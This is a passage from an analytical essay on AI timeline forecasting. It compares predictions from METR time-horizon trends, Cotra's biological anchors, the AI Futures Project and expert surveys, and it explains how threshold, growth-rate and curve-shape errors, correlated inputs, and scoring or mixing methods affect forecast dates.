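| Capability: Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Full automation of coding | One-year tasks at 80% success | Doubles every 4 months | Mid-2028 | – |
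| Capability: Kwa, 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | Two million times the effective compute of January 2026 | 13× a year at first | 2032 | – |
| Capability: AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | AI can replace a company's human researchers | Several trends | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, across methods |
| Judgement: Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at every desk job | – | – | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

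Some of these forecasters disagree about the future, while others are predicting different things.

### Different events

The choice of event matters a great deal: both groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel dated a hard AI milestone about 20 years later than an easy one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from a survey run between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050. The superforecasters, generalists with a good forecasting record, said 2028 and 2047.

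The dates of 2050 and 2047 assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without this assumption, the experts' median date moves to about 2057. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065.

On average, the panel also gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. Their forecasts imply only about a 20% chance (80% of 25%) that AI will beat professionals at every desk job by 2039. The experts apparently think AI could transform the world before it outperforms professionals at all office work.

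Kokotajlo and Lifland's April medians for automated coding, mid-2028 and mid-2030, are 20 to 22 years earlier than the experts' date of 2050. The difference between the events being forecast does not explain the whole gap. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of a similar event by 2039.

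The panel's standard also includes a cost limit and requires a commercial product, the panel answered six months earlier, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. These smaller differences hardly account for a gap of more than a decade. The main disagreement is about what happens after AI can do research. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to supply the missing skills quickly, whereas the panel's forecasts put two decades between eight-hour software tasks and the professional standard.

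The experts also seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours would take only 1.2 more doublings, but their median date for that was 2030, at least three years later. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views.

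Forecasts can also use similar names for different systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes progress towards an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision, while the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher would let a company dismiss all its human researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition is fixed, the way a survey frames its question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

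### What a threshold error costs

If the threshold is too low by a factor of E, the date formula gives a date that is too early by D × log₂(E), where D is the doubling time. The same error in the threshold therefore shifts the date much further when the quantity grows slowly.

| Quantity | Growth | Years per factor of ten | Years per four factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, in Cotra's projection | Doubles every 2.5 years | 8.3 | 33 |
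| Effective compute, as Cotra expected | 3.6× a year | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Effective compute, as later measured | 10.7× a year | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| METR's time horizon, from 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | 1.2 | 4.8 |

Estimates of the brain's processing power commonly span four orders of magnitude. This uncertainty spreads the forecast dates over 33 years if forecasters wait for hardware of a fixed price to match the brain, but over only about four years if they extend the recent growth of effective compute. The spread is even smaller for forecasts based on time horizons, where thresholds of a working month and a hundred working years give dates less than four years apart.

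Cotra's anchors differ by much more. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Covering that gap takes 23 years at the growth rate she expected and 13 years at the measured rate.

These conversions assume that effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, an assumption that is least safe for the highest thresholds. Much of that growth comes from larger budgets. If budgets stopped growing while computing power per dollar rose 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and each further factor of ten would take a year and a half instead of one year.

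For time horizons, the conversion also assumes every doubling is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates that this is wrong below 30 minutes but a better approximation for the longer tasks that matter to current forecasts.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

Even with a sensible threshold, a forecaster can get the wrong date if the test overstates what AI can do at work. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with success rates on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's research tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

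In the date formula, factors of 33 and 41 equal 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. If horizons on real work double every 131 days, this puts them a little under two years behind. That lag matters a great deal to a forecast for 2028 but explains little of the difference between 2028 and 2050.

Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is more damaging. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. A widening gap means that the trend's growth rate is also too high for real work, so the further away a forecast date is, the longer the delay. However, four months is a short time over which to judge a trend.

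The required success rate also affects the comparison. OpenAI's horizon at 80% success is about 12 minutes, based on Naam's figures. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), so the horizon at 50% success is probably between two and three hours.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. This could badly distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can never reach 80%. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam could not test this because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

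### Growth errors increase with distance

An error in the threshold shifts the predicted date by the same number of years whether the event is near or far. An error in the growth rate changes the length of every doubling, so it shifts the date more when many doublings remain.

As an illustration, the next table shows how long effective compute would take to grow from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to the medians of four of Cotra's anchors if growth never slowed.

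| Anchor | Distance | Years at 3.6× a year | Years at 10.7× a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³¹ FLOP | 8 factors of ten | 14.4 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 11.5 | 20.6 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁸ | 15 | 27.0 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 18 | 32.4 | 17.5 | 14.9 |

With faster growth, disagreement about the threshold also makes less difference to the date. The first and last anchors are 18 years apart at the slower rate and less than ten at the faster one.

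Differences in growth rates explain most of the gap between Cotra's model and recent forecasts. By the dates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, correcting the growth rates accounts for 13 of the 23 years between her median and Crox's 2030, and Davidson's allowance for automated research accounts for the other ten. The split depends on which change comes first, because automated research saves fewer years when growth is already faster.

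In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, the slower rate would reach a one-month horizon about nine months later than the faster rate, and a hundred-year horizon almost three years later.

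People who agree on the growth rate can still disagree about the date. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in April 2026 Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland assumed 4.5, but their medians were two years apart. Going from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes to a working year takes 10.7 doublings, so the half-month difference in doubling time accounts for only about five months of that gap. The rest must come from their other settings and manual adjustments. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

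### The shape of the curve

The choice of curve can matter more than either number. Suppose, as an illustration, that some measure of AI has risen from 1% to 10% of its threshold in 20 years. The remaining wait depends on how the forecaster extends it:

| Shape | Reasoning | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The measure gains 9 percentage points every 20 years and needs 90 more | 200 years |
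| Exponential | It grew tenfold in 20 years and needs to do so again | 20 years |
| Hyperbola | The second tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the first | 2 years |

All three curves pass through the same two points. More data can usually rule out one or two of them, but only if the measure has a meaningful scale. A count of discoveries or an expert's impression of "how far we have come" often lacks one.

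In 2012, Hanson based a forecast on experts' impressions of progress. According to Erdil, he asked AI experts how much of the way to human-level ability the field had come in the past 20 years and extrapolated their answers to a century or more. An answer of "a fifth" would imply 100 years in total at a steady pace. The method assumes that progress won't accelerate, and deep learning took off that same year.

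Extrapolations from milestone lists are just as sensitive. Korotayev and Modis used similar lists, but Korotayev projected a singularity and Modis a slowdown. Even when the curve was kept the same, adding the single AI milestone moved the end of one series by 15 years.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Kurzweil, Korotayev and Epoch AI each have a row giving 2029 in the first table, based on different kinds of evidence. Korotayev's date does not support the other two, because his curve does not predict human-level AI.

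More often, forecasts agree because they share an input:

| Shared input | Forecasts that use it |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation | Cotra's model; Davidson's, which built on hers; Erdil's argument from the brain |
| Epoch AI's data on compute and algorithms | Crox's rerun of Davidson's model; Epoch AI's own forecasts |
| METR's time horizons | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April forecasts; Greenblatt's trend |
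| METR's November report on Anthropic | New forecasts by Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project |
| Modis's list of milestones | Kurzweil's chart; Korotayev's curve; Modis's own curves |

METR's November 5 report had the widest effect. Within a week, Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, all argued that it supported earlier dates.

These forecasters also influence one another. Cotra works at METR, though not on that report, and she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her article. Lifland and colleagues used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their methods. A mistake in METR's estimate would therefore have made all these forecasters wrong in the same direction. Anthropic's redactions would make such a mistake hard for outsiders to find, and METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

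Davidson separated the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating, and became only moderately more convinced of the second. He argued that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back, but that the shortage could still become severe later.

A standard formula shows how little correlated forecasts add. If k forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

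σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Suppose six forecasts each have a typical error of three years. If their errors are independent, the average of the six has a typical error of 1.2 years. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.8, it is 2.7 years, so averaging all six is barely more accurate than using one.

Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and argue that the signal is stronger because all of them have moved towards earlier dates. The procedures differ, but survey respondents and traders see the same new AI systems and can read the same published models, so a single surprise such as ChatGPT can move all three. The shared movement is still evidence, since the surprise was real, but it shouldn't be treated as three independent pieces of evidence.

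### Why a narrow range can mislead

A forecaster's range usually covers only the uncertainty the model includes. Roodman, for instance, assumes that his growth equation is correct when he gives a range of 16 years either side. A closer fit to past data would narrow that range, even if the equation stopped applying next year.

Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report less than three months later. Either an unlikely event occurred, METR's estimate is too high, or the forecasting model was wrong. The forecasters began looking for faults in the model.

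Their replacement forecasts are also close together, but the earliest, February 2027, comes only from simulations selected to match the new estimate. That date moves later if the simulations must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that speed-up implies slower growth than most of the selected simulations had.

One remedy is to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. For example, a model might put 90% of its probability between 2027 and 2029, while its user thinks there is a 60% chance that its main assumptions hold. If the assumptions fail, the user gives those years a 10% chance. The user's overall probability for those years is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. Lifland's manual adjustments in December 2025 had a similar effect. They moved the date by which he was 90% confident of automated coding from 2062 to 2085, but moved his median far less.

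## Scoring past forecasts and combining new ones

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score the predicted dates yet. But forecasts usually also include growth rates, probabilities and expectations for earlier years, which we can compare with events. The results help a forecaster decide how much to trust each method.

### What to check before the event

Forecasters can check a forecast's starting level and growth rate against new data soon after it is made, and checking them separately shows which one is wrong. Cotra's biological anchors model, for example, was close on spending but far too low on algorithmic progress, and this became clear decades before her median date. The threshold for transformative AI usually stays untested until AI gets near it.

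An intermediate prediction states what should happen by an earlier date if the forecast is right. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used, and he concluded that progress was not much faster than before. In a post for Redwood Research, he gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wished that the company had defined it more precisely and made intermediate predictions. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

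Probabilities need a different test, because one outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A few forecasts provide little evidence of whether a forecaster is too cautious or too confident. In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that AI could not yet do, and gave each about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the end of the year. She expected to get four right. If her probabilities are correct and the tasks are independent, she has a 33% chance of getting all five right, so a perfect result would not show that she had been too cautious.

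### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people for forecasts for 2025 and received 421 answers. Epoch AI published the results. The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the gain implied by the median forecast.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
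| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

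The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, but later respondents had much less left to predict because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

They did much worse on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the error. The forecasters also expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold.

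The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. If OpenAI had not raised the last rating, the score would have been 0.12. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

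Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. They forecast the year's benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected this later, so we can't tell from the results which group is right about the long run. Lifland and Erdil, for instance, disagree mainly about how much we can infer from benchmark scores about progress towards such machines.

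### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast events were moving relative to their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

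Across all their quantitative measures, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, with each category of prediction weighted equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power. In July 2026, with more data, the group put the figure at about 75%.

The results for individual measures varied widely. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified was well behind, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was either on pace (1.04) or well behind (0.66), depending on whether it is compared with the group's published curve or its model, which differed because the curve contained an error.

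In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of that year is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so full coding automation arrives in December 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, they arrive in about August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave later dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

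By November, the comparison had changed again. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Yet Naam found that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were more than 100 times as long as those on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. Whether events are ahead of or behind *AI 2027* depends heavily on the measure. Most of these grades come from the people who wrote the scenario, but they published all their quantitative predictions and outcomes, so others can check the grading.

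According to Longterm Wiki, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* overstated how far the forecasts had moved because they compared the forecasters' old most likely year with their new median. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next five years 10%, and later years the remaining 30%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A reporter who compared the two would see a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

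### The 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so she expected 2.3 doublings, or one every five months.

Five weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, first reporting a horizon of about 14.5 hours and then correcting it to 12 in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Counted in doublings, even the corrected figure is more than halfway from the January record to 24 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once. Cotra wrote in March that her forecast looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

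In November, Faisal relayed a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. Her January forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index was too low, since the record had reached 174 by November.

The measured outcome is uncertain. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours, which in doublings is only a quarter of the way to 24 hours. Cotra's January forecast still looks too low, but the size of the error depends on how METR analyses its data.

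### Famous successes and lucky dates

People tend to remember forecasters who did well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in a 2021 essay about the next five years, then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

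Kokotajlo's predictions were detailed enough that luck is unlikely to explain the whole record. But picking the best forecaster afterwards always makes forecasting look easier than it is. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 11 would get at least nine right. The AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because it recorded everyone's answers in advance.

A predicted date can also be right because errors cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects ten doublings of 1.2 years each, when the event actually needs 12 doublings of one year. Both give 12 years, so the date is right. But if the next event needs ten more doublings, the same forecaster, still assuming 1.2 years each, will predict it two years too late. Human-level AI in 2029 would make Kurzweil's best-known date correct, but his curve for the price of computing would still have been wrong by a factor of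 hundreds.

### Is AI always 30 years away?

According to "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always expect AGI in about 30 years. *Forecasting* quotes the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's 2020 model fits the law too. If forecasters arrive at 30 years whatever method they use, their dates contain little information about when AGI will arrive.

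The events in the following table differ, but they are all broad enough to test the claim roughly.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | By 2023 | 30 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | 30 |
| Legg | 2009 | 2028 | 19 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Legg | 2023 | 2028 | 5 |
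| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |

Three of the nine forecasts are exactly 30 years ahead, and quoting only those would make the law look exact. If the law were true, each forecaster's date would also move a year later every year. Legg's and Kurzweil's dates have not changed, and Cotra's moved ten years earlier within two years. These nine forecasts are not a random sample, but they show that the law has many exceptions.

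There may still be some truth in it. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting and far enough away that a wrong forecast won't embarrass anyone soon, so people with little evidence may choose it. That is a reason to check the evidence behind such a date, but it doesn't indicate whether AI will arrive earlier or later.

### Mixing distributions

When methods disagree, *Forecasting* suggests combining them in a mixture. The forecaster gives each method a weight, the chance that it is the right one to rely on, and uses the weights to average the methods' probabilities for each date. All the distributions must concern the same event, so someone with a forecast for automated coding has to add an estimate of the further wait for transformative AI before including it.

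The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows the chance of transformative AI by the end of the year at the top, under each of three methods.

| Method | Weight | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trend | 50% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Training compute | 30% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Record of failure | 20% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
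| Mixture | | 14% | 29% | 51% | 62% | 73% | 86% |

For 2035, the calculation is

0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 51%

so the mixture's median is in 2035. Averaging the three medians (2030, 2040 and 2100) with the same weights gives 2047, a date by which the mixture puts the chance at about 70%.

The average of the medians is so much later because a single distant date can shift it by any amount. If the third method's median were 2300 instead of 2100, the average would move to 2087. The mixture would hardly change. Even if the third method gave no chance before 2036, the mixture would still reach 49% by the end of 2035. Averaging also fails when a method has no median, for instance because it gives AI less than a 50% chance of ever arriving. And it produces a single date, which hides the mixture's 14% chance that AI arrives by 2028 and its 14% chance that AI doesn't arrive before 2101.

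Changing the weight on the capability trend, while the other two methods share the rest in the same 3:2 ratio, has these effects:

| Weight on capability trend | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 65% | 2040 |
| 50% | 29% | 73% | 2035 |
| 70% | 37% | 81% | 2033 |

### Choosing the weights

Scores can improve the weights over time. After each test, the forecaster multiplies each method's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. In the example, the capability trend gave a 75% probability that transformative AI would not arrive by the end of 2028, and the other two methods gave 95% and 98%. If it has not arrived by then, the weight on the capability trend falls from 50% to 44%, and the other two rise to 33% and 23%. A couple of years without transformative AI count only slightly against a method with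 an early median. Intermediate predictions can shift the weights faster if the methods give them different probabilities.

A method deserves little or no weight if nothing connects the trend it extrapolates to transformative AI. Lists of past milestones have this problem, and tests of them, such as Modis's count of missed milestones, depend on what counts as a milestone. Methods that rely on the same data, such as two extrapolations of METR's time horizons, should share one weight.

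It is best to weight the methods before seeing their results, because an unwelcome date is a bad reason to discard one. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about automated coding, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. When the project switched to coding uplift in August, Lifland and colleagues cited the unclear threshold and strong disagreement about whether the trend should bend upwards, neither of which depends on the date the trend gives.

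Giving a method a very small weight instead of none mainly changes the forecast chances of very early or very late arrival. A method with a weight of 5% can add at most five percentage points to the combined chance that transformative AI arrives by a given date. That rarely moves the median much, but it can nearly double a 5% chance of very early arrival.

### When to overrule a model

A forecaster should adjust a model's output when the model leaves out something specific, such as a shortage of chips or new regulation, and there is some basis for estimating its effect. Evidence that the model is wrong is another good reason. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November. Suppose that a forecaster had 80% confidence in the model beforehand, and thought that such a speed-up had a 30% chance if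 the model was wrong. If METR's estimate is correct, that confidence should fall to at most

0.8 × 4% / (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%) = 35%

General caution is a weaker reason to adjust a model's date, because it can push the date in either direction. Publishing the model's output alongside the adjusted forecast, as the AI Futures Project did in December 2025, lets readers later score the adjustment separately. Lifland's adjustment put his date for automated coding about a year and a half after the model's, but by April he had moved it to slightly before the model's original date.
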